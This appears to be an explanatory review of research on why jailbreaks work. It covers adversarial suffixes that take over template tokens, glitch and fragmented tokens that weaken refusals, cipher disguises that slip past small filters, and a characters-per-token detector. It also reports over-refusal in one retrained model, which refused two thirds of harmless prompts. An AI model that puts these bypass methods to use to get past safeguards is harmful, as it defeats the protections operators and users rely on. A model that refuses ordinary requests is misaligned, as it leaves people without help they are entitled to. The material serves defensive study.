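Refusals depend partly on the template tokens that follow the user's message. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues removed these tokens and sent the same harmful requests. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, Qwen2-7B's from 98.0% to 81.3% and Llama-2-7B's from 100% to 85.3%. They also found that activations at the last token of the user's message grouped mainly by whether the prompt was harmful, while activations at the last template token grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse.

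Models usually refuse harmful requests, so their internal signals for harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues separated them by adding a question to each request that asked whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", a word also typical of refusals. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction changed the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly made negative wording more likely.

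GCG suffixes lowered the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. In those cases, the model answered even though its activations still marked the request as harmful. A detector that used only the harmfulness signal caught 91% to 100% of the successful suffix attacks on the three models.

### Blocking the suffix and copying its effect

These results suggest that a suffix takes effect at the template tokens. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif tested this directly in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, using the 1,200 suffixes made on Gemma-2-2B. They combined each suffix with 741 harmful requests, for nearly 900,000 prompts. The strongest suffixes worked on 20% to 60% of the requests, although each was optimized for only one. The 1,200 suffixes are not fully independent, because they come from 300 searches and include strings from intermediate steps.

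The experiments rely on how these models move information between tokens. A model processes a prompt in layers, and in each layer a step called attention lets every token take in information from the tokens before it. This is the only way information passes from one token to another, so a suffix can't change how the model processes the request before it. It can only influence the template tokens and the answer, which come after it.

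Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the suffix's influence on one group of later tokens at a time. When they blocked its influence on the template tokens, almost all the attacks failed, even though the suffix could still directly influence the answer tokens. Blocking its influence on the affirmative opening made attacks fail only occasionally.

The template tokens might matter only because the model chooses its first word there, and without the suffix's influence it doesn't choose "Sure". To test this, the researchers supplied the affirmative opening themselves and blocked the route again. For most suffixes, over 60% of the attacks still failed. Many suffixes also made a supplied opening more effective than a meaningless string of exclamation marks did. On this model, then, a suffix does more than force the first words, which fits the finding that GCG still sometimes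 succeeded after Qi and colleagues' extra training.

Models probably differ in how much more than a supplied opening it takes to override a refusal. Without any suffix, Kwon's supplied opening removed nearly all refusals from Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the 7-billion-parameter version still refused 24% of the time.

Blocking the route shows that it is necessary. To test whether it is also sufficient, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 300 pairs of attempts, each with one failed and one successful attempt at the same request. They copied the attention step's output at the template tokens from the successful attempt into the failed one, changing nothing else. Most of the failed attempts then succeeded. Also copying the output at the first few answer tokens raised the share slightly, and including more tokens added little.

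Experiments that overwrite activations can give misleading results. In one of Kwon's tests, replacing activations with those from harmful requests restored refusals to 100%, but so did replacing them with those from harmless requests. Any large disturbance disrupted the model's processing, and it defaulted to refusing. The blocking result therefore calls for some caution, since those attacks also failed after a disturbance. The copying result is harder to explain this way, because the model gave a harmful answer to a particular request, which a random disturbance is unlikely to produce.

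### Measuring the suffix's share

If the suffix takes control of the template tokens, it should account for most of the information that reaches them. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured this with a dominance score. In each layer, the attention step's output at the last template token is a list of numbers, y, which is the sum of contributions from all the tokens up to that point. Let g be the part of the sum that comes from one group of tokens, such as the suffix. The group's dominance is

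D = (g · y) / (y · y)

where the dot again means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up. The score measures how far the group's contribution points in the same direction as the total, as a fraction of the total's own length. Suppose that y is (4, 2), so that y · y = 20:

| Source | Contribution | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Request | (1, 0) | 4/20 = 0.2 |
| Suffix | (3, 1) | 14/20 = 0.7 |
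| Everything else | (0, 1) | 2/20 = 0.1 |
| Total | (4, 2) | 1 |

The scores add up to 1, though a group whose contribution opposes the total gets a negative score. Attention weights alone would be a poorer measure, because a token with a large weight can still contribute little.

With one request about making a bomb, the request's share in the template token began to fade after the seventh layer, and a successful suffix dominated the token from about the 16th layer on. Ben-Tov and colleagues also compared six kinds of suffix on 30 harmful requests: random characters or words, an irrelevant fact, an instruction about style, an insistent demand for a harmless greeting, a handwritten demand for compliance, and GCG suffixes. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any other kind.

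Random strings are also strange text, but they did not dominate the template tokens as these suffixes did. A suffix works because of the particular tokens that the search selected. Surprisal can therefore help a monitor recognise such a suffix, but it does not measure what makes the suffix work.

Dominance also helps explain why some suffixes work on many requests. If the suffix largely determines the activations at the template tokens, the preceding request matters less. The researchers took 350 suffixes of varying strength and averaged each one's dominance over 30 requests. In the 20th layer, the rank correlation between dominance and the share of requests on which the suffix worked was 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. For 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest correlation in any layer was 0.62. The relationship held even among attempts that the model refused,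 so it isn't just a side effect of the model complying.

The correlation of 0.55 is moderate, so dominance only roughly predicts how widely a suffix works, even though the suffixes that worked most widely all had unusually high dominance. Dominance measures how much a suffix contributes, but not what that contribution encodes. A suffix could presumably dominate the template tokens and push them in a direction that has little to do with refusal. This may be why Ball and colleagues' push, which measures direction, is also a good predictor.

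### Turning the dominance down

In a further experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues reduced the suffix's dominance to see whether the attacks would fail. A defender doesn't know which tokens are the suffix, so they considered every contribution from the user's message to the template tokens. They picked the 1% with the largest attention weights and cut them to a tenth of their size. They tested this on 1,500 attack prompts per model, chosen so that about 60% worked before the change. To check whether the change made the models less capable, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older model.

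| Model | Attack success | MMLU accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 56.7% → 55.7% | 65.6% → 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 57.5% → 56.9% | 35.2% → 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% |

Attack success fell by more than half on every model, while scores on the other tests fell by about two percentage points or less. This is good evidence that strong contributions to the template tokens cause the attacks to succeed. Suppression is less well tested as a defence. The suffixes came from searches on the unmodified models, so the figures don't measure how well suppression would hold up against a search run with it in place. The effect was also weakest on the largest of the three models, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

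### Refusal features, token by token

Dominance is measured over the suffix as a whole. Yeo and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to follow the loss of refusal one token at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a list of many thousands. Many of these features correspond to concepts people can recognise, such as violence or apology.

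The researchers first looked for the features that mattered for refusals in seven categories of harm. Seven features mattered in every category on Gemma-2-2B, and ten did on Llama-3.1-8B. They treated these as refusal features and the more specialised ones as harm features. Turning down the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by about half on both models, compared with 5% on Gemma and 19% on Llama for features chosen at random. So the harm features help to switch on the refusal features. This fits Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal, and it means a suffix could act on either set of features.

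To measure a suffix's effect, Yeo and colleagues calculated a suppression rate:

suppression = (activity before − activity after) / activity before

For example, if the refusal features' activity falls from 10 to 2.8, the rate is 0.72. Complete suffixes averaged 0.72 on Gemma and 0.35 on Llama. Adding the tokens one by one showed that the activity can fall abruptly. In one example on Gemma, most of the drop came with a single word that presented the request as fiction. After that word, turning down the harm features as well made much less difference, as if the word had already had the same effect.

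These suffixes were readable phrases with words such as "satirical", because GCG had not worked on either model in the researchers' tests. The experiment therefore shows how framing words weaken refusal features, but not whether gibberish does so in the same way. *From Stories to Features* (2026) partly fills this gap by using suffixes from a faster version of GCG. Across several models, these suffixes shifted the activations at the last template token away from safety-related concepts and towards their opposites, such as generating harmful content or disclosing secrets. Ben-Tov and colleagues identified the same position by blocking and copying. But the 2026 paper's evidence is a before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't show whether these shifts cause the model to comply.

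### Larger models and other attacks

Most of the evidence about suffixes comes from models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran their blocking and copying experiments only on Gemma-2-2B. Arditi and colleagues' results on larger models support the claim that refusal has a direction, but they did not test suffixes on those models. Training has also changed; GPT-5, for example, was rewarded for cautious partial answers. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so their first tokens are neither a refusal nor an affirmative opening. A suffix would have to keep its effect through the reasoning or act on the reasoning itself, and experiments on models that answer immediately can't show whether it would do either.

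Almost all of this work also concerns strings from one family of searches, placed after the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reports that when the optimised tokens come before the request, attacks can succeed even though attention at most layers stays mainly on the request. This counts against attention dominance as a general explanation of such attacks. It doesn't overturn the account of suffixes, partly because the study measured how much the start of the answer attended to each part of the prompt, not what reached the template tokens. A string placed before the request can also change how the model processes the request itself, which a suffix can't do because it comes afterwards.

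## Why do rare or broken-up tokens weaken refusals and filters?

An adversarial suffix leaves the request as it is and takes over the positions where the model determines its first words. Rare or broken-up tokens can instead change how the request itself reaches the model. A model has learned almost nothing about an under-trained token, so it can't work out what the token means, but it has learned a lot about the pieces of a fragmented word and can often work out the word from them. The evidence that fragmentation weakens refusals is much stronger than the evidence that under-trained tokens do.

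### Tokens the model never learned

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding the best-known under-trained tokens by accident. They were grouping GPT tokens with similar embeddings and looking up the token nearest the middle of each group. The same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", kept turning up even though they were unrelated to the groups. Many of them were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

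When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins then had a version of GPT-3 repeat every token in the vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 seemed to get wrong. ChatGPT failed to repeat 374 of them correctly. About 241 of these were parts of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". The other 133 or so had stranger effects. The GPT-3 model's replies to them included claims not to have heard, unrelated words and insults. By mid-February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT.

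Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per post. Its most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, so their usernames were probably common enough in the text used to build the tokenizer to get their own tokens. OpenAI may then have left such posts out of the model's training text.

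A token's input embedding starts as random numbers, and the model learns a better one only when the token appears in training. If the token never appears, its embedding stays near its starting value, unless the developers use weight decay, which steadily shrinks it towards zero. In both cases, the rest of the model receives numbers that it has not learned to process.

Land and Bartolo provide good evidence that a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's causes under-trained tokens. The developers of GPT-NeoX built the tokenizer and trained the model on the same text, and only 10 of its tokens were confirmed as under-trained. OLMo v1.7 uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it had 178. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200, compared with 49 and 67 for two sizes of GPT-2.

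A single document can create such a token. The tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for computer code, has several long tokens of Latin filler text. They all come from one file that repeated the text to show how long a variable name could be. Byte-pair encoding also leaves behind fragments such as " TheNitrome", which is a token only because it was an intermediate merge in building " TheNitromeFan".

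### Finding them from the weights

Land and Bartolo use a model's weights to look for under-trained tokens. Most of the models they studied have one embedding for reading each token and another for predicting it. In these models, they look for reading embeddings with a length close to zero.

Other models use one embedding for both purposes. Its length is less informative, because training also adjusts it when the token does not appear. At every step, training lowers the scores of tokens that were not the correct next token. Tokens that are never correct get pushed the same way each time, so their embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference u, and compute how far each token's embedding e points away from it:

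distance = 1 − (e · u) / (length of e × length of u)

Suppose u is (3, 4), which has length 5. A token with embedding (6, 8) has a cosine distance from u of 1 − 50/(10 × 5) = 0, so it is highly suspect. A token with embedding (4, −3) has a distance of 1 − 0/(5 × 5) = 1, so it is probably fine.

They then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that would make a model almost certain to repeat a normal token. If the model gives a token a probability below 1% on every prompt, they count it as under-trained. They could check the method on OLMo v1.7 because its training data is public. They tested all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained, 175 of which were in the 2% shortlist.

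A developer can therefore compile a list of under-trained tokens once per model and check prompts against it. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer way to build the list, by searching for tokens that make the model's next-token entropy unusually high, and reports better accuracy than earlier methods on ten models.

### Repairing them

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repair, uses a broader definition, under which a token is a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. This covers 12% to 19.5% of the vocabulary in the ten models tested, compared with the 0.1–1% that Land and Bartolo typically found. Many of these tokens are probably well trained, since a model can understand a word and still miscount its letters.

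Among earlier repairs, *GlitchProber* (2024) corrects activations while the model runs, and the later GlitchEdit rewrites the embeddings of the affected tokens. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) instead adds a small component that switches on only when needed.

GlitchPatch leaves the model unchanged and replaces the glitch token with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spell the same text. Simply deleting the tokenizer's rule for making the glitch token can break normal tokens, because the tokenizer builds some of them from glitch tokens. For example, it uses the glitch token "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure". On Qwen3.8-27B, deleting these rules repaired 41% of glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of normal ones. Since normal tokens are far more numerous, the overall share of glitch tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

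Tang and colleagues instead searched for the best replacement for each glitch token and swapped it in only where that token appeared in a prompt. This repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average and left normal tokens unchanged. In the same tests, GlitchCleaner repaired 71%, GlitchEdit 58% and GlitchProber 25%.

### Do under-trained tokens make a model comply?

The best-documented effect of these tokens is erratic output. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 7,895 glitch tokens from seven models of the time and sorts the failures they cause into five types. Spelling mistakes and random characters were the most common. In one example, removing a space from a question about the game studio Nitrome made an older OpenAI model talk about curry.

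It isn't obvious why under-trained tokens would help an attacker. If one replaces an important word, the model may be unable to interpret the request. If one is added to the request instead, it might disturb the model's processing, but Kwon's experiments on a small model suggest that a large disturbance can also make a model refuse.

Two studies from 2026 do report unsafe answers. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, found that glitch tokens readily got past safety training. GlitchEdit reduced the average rate of unsafe outputs from 96.36% to 2.87%. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues gave three models 1,000 harmful prompts each, all containing a glitch token. On average, 23.4% of the outputs were unsafe before the repair and 6.1% after.

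The second result suggests that the tokens themselves make some difference, because GlitchPatch changes the tokens but not the text. But the study doesn't report how often the models answered the same requests without glitch tokens, so it isn't clear how much of the 23.4% is due to the tokens. The study also drew its tokens from the broad definition, which includes many that the model just can't spell or count.

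*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* also reports that the effect carries over to models with other tokenizers. This casts doubt on under-training as the cause, because a string that is one untrained token in one vocabulary will usually be several ordinary tokens in another. Land and Bartolo mention the risk to safeguards as a possibility but did not measure it.

The evidence that under-trained tokens cause compliance is thin. It comes mainly from one group of researchers, and it doesn't separate tokens the model never learned from strings that are odd in other ways. A better test would compare a model's responses to the same harmful requests with an under-trained token added, with a rare but well-trained word added instead, and with nothing added.

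### Models can read broken-up words

Fragmentation is a different problem because the model often still understands the request. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models handle words split in unusual ways. It used the same text and changed only the split into tokens, for instance by replacing the single token "newest" with "new" and "est", or with six single letters. Ordinary users can't choose the split, but the test separates its effect from that of a misspelling.

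They tested three models on 20 benchmarks, and the table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models had probably never seen text split like this in training. Their order in the table matches the order of their normal scores, so stronger models seem to cope better.

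The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only been pre-trained, and the version tuned as an assistant could both repeat over 90% of oddly split words correctly. But neither could reliably tell a correctly spelt word split into unfamiliar pieces from a misspelt one. The base version scored 48.2% and the tuned version 55.8% on a test where guessing would give 50%.

A base model continues the apparent errors with misspelt nonsense of its own, such as "I aam glade tio hear", while a tuned model answers in normal English. Zheng and colleagues trace the tuned model's ability to do this to the stage where developers train it on questions paired with good answers. The ability depended on a template that clearly separates the question from the answer. When they trained a small model without the template, the share of correctly spelt words in its answers fell from 79% to 7%.

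Helpfulness therefore carries over to text quite unlike the training examples, and we might expect refusal to carry over too.

### What the model learned to refuse

Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, found that refusing carries over much less well. They measured how strongly a model leans towards refusing at the first word of its answer. Before a model turns its predictions into probabilities, it gives every token a raw score. The researchers took the highest score among words that typically begin a refusal and subtracted the highest score among words that typically begin a compliant answer:

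gap = best refusal score − best compliance score

If the refusal word scores d higher than the compliance word, it is eᵈ times as likely. When "Sorry" scores 12 and "Sure" scores 7, "Sorry" is about 150 times as likely as "Sure". If breaking up the request changes the scores to 6 and 8, "Sure" becomes about seven times as likely as "Sorry".

On harmful requests in normal spelling, the average gap was 9.0 to 15.7 in three tuned models and 1.6 to 2.6 in their base versions, so most of the refusal signal comes from tuning. The researchers then broke up words in the requests in ways that people could still read. In five tuned models, they found alterations that made the gap negative for 80% to 100% of the requests that the model had been inclined to refuse. Because they searched for such alterations, the high rates mainly show that they usually exist.

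A negative gap does not always lead to a harmful answer. An AI judge rated 167 answers, from four models, for which the gap had turned negative. It rated 48% as at least partly harmful (29% to 65%, depending on the model) and 18% as fully harmful. In the other cases, the model may have misinterpreted the request, or its answer may have become more cautious as it went on.

The researchers think refusals weaken because pre-training exposes a model to plenty of messy text, while safety training uses clean text. They scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. If as few as one in 10,000 examples were fragmented, the chance of finding none would be under 5%, assuming the examples were a random sample and the scanner missed nothing.

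The scanner caught nearly all heavily altered test prompts, but only 30% of those with the fewest inserted spaces. The result also applies only to public data. The companies that made the five models may have trained them on fragmented prompts, which outsiders can't check.

To test whether the models could still recognize the words, the researchers gave them 20 fragmented words related to harmful requests and asked what each referred to. Accuracy ranged from 30% for Gemma-3-4B to 60% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Zheng and colleagues found 90%, perhaps because their models only had to repeat the word, not identify it, and because only the tokens had changed, not the spelling or spacing. The test is weak evidence by itself because it used only 20 words and didn't compare the results with guessing. The harmful answers are better evidence that the models often understood enough of the request.

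The effect also seems to depend on which words break up. Almost any change to a letter changed the tokens, but only 13% to 25% of the changes moved the gap by more than one point, mostly those in the words that made the request harmful. On Qwen-3-4B, special characters that added tokens without splitting those words had less than half the effect of spaces that did split them. In a further test on six models, changing one of those words produced more apparent successes than changing a neutral word on all six. When a judge checked whether the answers were actually harmful, this held for only four.

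One competing explanation is that unfamiliar tokens have weaker associations with everything, including harm. Li, Wu and Liu reject this because the base models have so little refusal signal that could be weakened. But refusals learned in safety training could depend on associations from pre-training that broken-up words activate only weakly. This explanation also fits the results and is compatible with a gap in the training data.

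### Filling the gap in the training data

If refusals weaken because the training data lacked examples of fragmented requests, adding them should help. Li, Wu and Liu trained the models further on harmful requests paired with refusals, with half of the requests fragmented. They then attacked each model with many randomly altered versions of 200 other harmful requests. They also counted how often each model refused 250 harmless prompts.

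By their count, this closed the gap in three of the five model families. They list these runs as the best trade-offs for the three:

| Model | Attack success | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% → 1.5% | 6.0% → 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% → 30.5% | 11.2% → 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% → 29.5% | 7.2% → 8.4% |

"Closed" seems to overstate the result for Mistral and Llama, where most of the previously successful attacks still worked. Gemma became much safer, but it also refused two thirds of harmless prompts, which would make it useless as an assistant. Lu and colleagues saw a milder form of this over-refusal when they added 1,000 ordinary refusals to a model's training data. Learning to refuse more of everything seems easier for a model than learning to recognise a harmful word in pieces.

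The researchers also tried training on comparisons between better and worse answers. This hardly changed how often the models refused harmless prompts, but it didn't reliably make attacks less successful. On Mistral, attack success fell from 35% to an average of 26% across four runs with different random starting points, but one run ended at 37%.

These experiments trained only a small set of added parameters on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so a large developer might do better with full training and more varied data. Written reasoning may help too. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, successful attacks fell from 11 of 200 requests (5.5%) to 3 (1.5%). The researchers suggest that the model reconstructs the meaning of the broken-up words before it decides whether to refuse. If so, the many current models that reason before answering should be less vulnerable than the ones in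 the table, but this is a small result from a single model.

### When the filter can't read what the model can

Filters fail for a different reason. A filter is often much smaller than the model it protects and has been trained on less disguised text, so the model may be able to read a request that the filter can't, as with ciphers.

Hackett, Birch and colleagues found in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025) that six commercial and open filters often missed kinds of altered text that large language models can still interpret.

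Some filters are less vulnerable to this. Li, Wu and Liu also tested Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter filter, on their randomly altered requests, and it flagged about 95% of them. With the filter, attack success fell from 37% to 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 35% to 7% on Mistral-7B, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by only 0.8 percentage points on each. This was a much better trade-off than any of the retraining achieved. A filter about as large as the model can apparently recognise many fragmented requests that the model fails to refuse, though running it adds considerable computation to each prompt.

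The mismatch can also grow when an operator upgrades the model but keeps the old filter, since Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models are better at reading broken-up text. Checking the answer as well as the prompt avoids part of the problem. Zheng and colleagues found that tuned models reply in normally split text even when the question is in pieces, so a filter that can't read the question may still be able to read the answer, unless the user has asked for the answer to be disguised too.

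## Can characters per token reveal disguised text?

A filter can count the tokens in an enciphered request even when it can't decipher the request. Disguised text breaks into many short tokens, and Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, used this to build a detector that needs only a tokenizer. It works very well on fully disguised English prompts. But short tokens also occur in some undisguised text, and adversarial suffixes can be made of long tokens.

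### One division and one threshold

The detector, called CPT filtering, splits a prompt into tokens and computes

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

where spaces count as characters. If the result is below a threshold, it flags the prompt.

The 613-character English passage takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 613/128 = 4.8 characters per token. Shifting each letter three places along the alphabet raises the count to 294 tokens and lowers the ratio to 613/294 = 2.1. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so only the plain passage gets through.

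Writing text as binary digits has an even larger effect. Each letter becomes eight digits, and some tokenizers give every digit its own token. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one such tokenizer, which uses eight tokens for a letter written this way, so the ratio of characters per token is close to 1.

The method takes little extra compute because a model has to tokenize every prompt anyway, which leaves only a count and a division. It also needs no examples of the cipher, since it looks for text unlike the text used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary. An operator can use a different tokenizer from the protected model's, as long as the threshold is set for the tokenizer doing the counting.

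### The test on five disguises

Zychlinski and Kainan collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and disguised each one in five ways: binary digits, Base64, the three-place letter shift, reversed text, and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. They computed characters per token for every prompt with four tokenizers. For each tokenizer, they chose the threshold that best separated the ordinary prompts from all the disguised ones together.

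| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy on reversed text | Accuracy on each other disguise | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

Some of these results also apply to newer models, because developers often reuse a tokenizer. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) reports that GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o.

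Zychlinski and Kainan also compared the ratio with perplexity, which they computed with three small models of 270 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Perplexity clearly separated disguised prompts from ordinary ones only when combined with characters per token. They show this in plots without error rates, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

Perplexity might fail to flag binary text because the digits are easy to predict. Suppose each digit is a separate token. After a few groups of digits, a model can assign almost all of its probability to 0 and 1. If both are equally likely, each digit has a surprisal of 1 bit, and the text has a perplexity of 2. That is lower than for most English prose, so a filter that flags high perplexity would let the text through. The text would still have very few characters per token.

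### How many ordinary prompts does it flag?

The study doesn't report a false-alarm rate, but its accuracy figures imply one. With Qwen 3's tokenizer, accuracy is 99.6% on each of four very different disguises (Base64, binary, shifted and leetspeak). The filter is unlikely to miss exactly the same share of each, and all four tests use the same ordinary prompts, so the most likely explanation is that nearly all the errors are ordinary prompts that the filter wrongly flags.

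Each of these tests has as many ordinary prompts as disguised ones, so an error rate of 0.4% over both groups is equivalent to 0.8% of the ordinary prompts, or about 160 of the 19,816. The same calculation gives 0.8% for GPT-4o's tokenizer, 0.4% for Llama 3.2's and 1.2% for Gemma 3's.

Reversed text provides a check on this inference. Its error rate with Qwen 3 is 0.6%, or 1.2 errors for every 100 ordinary prompts and their 100 reversed versions. If 0.8 of these are false alarms, the other 0.4 are reversed prompts that the filter missed. With all five disguises, there are 500 disguised prompts for every 100 ordinary ones, and the total is still 0.8 false alarms and 0.4 misses. That is 1.2 errors in 600, or 0.2%, which matches the reported overall accuracy of 99.8%. The figures for the other three tokenizers match in the same way.

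The reported F1 score for all disguises together, 0.994 with Qwen 3, also fits, but only if ordinary prompts are the positive class. If disguised prompts were the positive class, the score would be about 0.999. Because the published figures are rounded, the false-alarm rates could be off by about 0.1 percentage points either way.

These rates are low for such a simple method, but 0.8% is 16 times the rate at which Anthropic's 2026 filter refused harmless queries in real use (0.05%). It has little effect on the overall accuracy of 99.8% because five out of six prompts in the test were disguised, so even a filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 83%.

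Zychlinski and Kainan chose their thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. This usually inflates results, but probably only slightly here, because they fitted one number per tokenizer to about 120,000 prompts. The mix of prompts matters more, because when most test prompts are disguised, the best threshold catches nearly all of them, even if it raises some false alarms. An operator who expects one disguised prompt in 10,000 would presumably set the threshold lower and accept missing more reversed text.

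It is also unclear how well the prompts represent what people send to a chatbot, because nearly 60% come from two of the seven datasets, one about science and one about the video game Dota 2.

### Ordinary text with short tokens

Plain English prose is well above the thresholds. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) measured nine collections of text, from poems to news and encyclopedia articles. With the tokenizers of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, the collections averaged from 3.9 characters per token for older poetry to 4.8 for web pages.

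However, averages over large collections don't guarantee much about a single short prompt. "Who am I?" has nine characters and should take four tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. Its ratio of 2.25 is below all four thresholds. Zychlinski and Kainan report that their method works on texts as short as about three tokens, and it may well catch disguised texts of that length. But an operator would probably want to exempt very short prompts or treat them separately.

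Computer code is less of a problem than one might expect. Roberts and colleagues compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text, including essays, technical papers, Python code, the digits of pi, random identifiers and emojis. Essays and code had the most characters per token and emojis had the fewest, with nearly a tenfold difference for most tokenizers. Ordinary code contains many English words, and developers include plenty of code in the text they use to build tokenizers.

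Strings without words tend to have fewer characters per token than ordinary text. *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on finding malicious software packages, gives the example of a seven-character variable name that takes six tokens, or about 1.2 characters per token, compared with 5.5 for "Hello World". Names of this kind are common in deliberately scrambled JavaScript. File fingerprints, passwords and the long identifiers in some web links also have few characters per token, and people paste them into chatbots for legitimate reasons.

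Suppose someone asks a question of 120 characters in 25 tokens and adds an identifier of 60 characters that takes 40 tokens. The question alone has 4.8 characters per token, but the whole prompt has 2.8 (180/65), which is below the threshold for GPT-4o's tokenizer. Long lists of numbers can also bring a prompt below the threshold, although this depends heavily on the tokenizer. Roberts and colleagues found that the ratio for the digits of pi was about twice as high with some tokenizers as with others.

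The study of CPT filtering doesn't break down its false alarms by type of prompt, so it isn't clear how many contain such strings. The rate would probably be higher than 0.8% for a programming assistant and lower for an essay-writing service.

### A second tokenizer for other scripts

Chinese and Arabic also have low ratios. A Chinese character often stands for a whole word or syllable, so even a tokenizer that handles Chinese well produces few characters per token. When Zychlinski and Kainan added the two languages to their plots, the ratio did not distinguish them well from disguised English.

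Their solution is to run the prompt through a second tokenizer that knows almost nothing but English. They use GPT-2's, from 2019. It has few tokens for Chinese characters, so it usually has to split a character into pieces made of one or more of its bytes. A piece of a character is not valid text. When a program turns it back into text by itself, the result is a placeholder symbol, which still counts as at least one character. Adding up the lengths of all the separately decoded tokens therefore gives more characters than the original had:

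expansion = total length of the separately decoded tokens / length of the prompt

For example, a three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens in GPT-2. Each token decodes to at least one character, so the total character count is at least 6 and the expansion is at least 6/3 = 2. English text gives exactly 1 because each token is a piece of the original. Base64, binary, leetspeak and shifted letters also give exactly 1 because they use only ordinary letters, digits and punctuation.

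The two tokenizers together give a simple rule. If the expansion is above 1, the prompt is in another script, and a low ratio is no reason to flag it. If the expansion is 1 and the ratio is low, the prompt is probably disguised.

This leaves out disguised text in other scripts, such as reversed Chinese. Zychlinski and Kainan chose not to study it because they knew of no solid evidence that such attacks work. The rule also has no separate case for mixed prompts. An English question with one emoji may have an expansion only slightly above 1, and treating it like a page of Arabic would make little sense. An operator would have to choose another cut-off or apply the rule to each part of the prompt.

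The rule doesn't help at all with languages that people write in the Latin alphabet but that were rare in the tokenizer's source text. Nepali, for example, has its own script, but much everyday writing online uses Latin letters. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane and colleagues, 2026) cites a health chatbot whose users wrote 61% of their queries this way.

On 1,000 texts in Romanized Nepali, the tokenizer that Qwen3 uses produced 0.380 tokens per character, and Llama 3.2's produced 0.374. These rates equal about 2.63 and 2.67 characters per token, just under the thresholds of 2.69 and 2.71. Since the text uses only Latin letters, its expansion in GPT-2 is 1, the same as for a cipher. The combined rule would therefore flag a large share of Romanized Nepali, perhaps more than half.

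Nobody seems to have tested CPT filtering on Romanized Nepali, so this is an inference from averages. Pant and colleagues also converted their texts automatically from the Nepali script, with one fixed spelling for each word. People who type Romanized Nepali vary their spelling, and unusual spellings tend to take more tokens. When Pant and colleagues tried different conversion rules on another sample, tokens per word changed by up to 14%, which would be enough to move the average across the threshold.

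It is hard to guess which other languages would have this problem. Roberts and colleagues had essays translated into many languages and found no significant correlation between a language's ratio and its share of a large collection of web pages. An operator would have to measure the ratio for each language its users write in.

### Text disguised only in part

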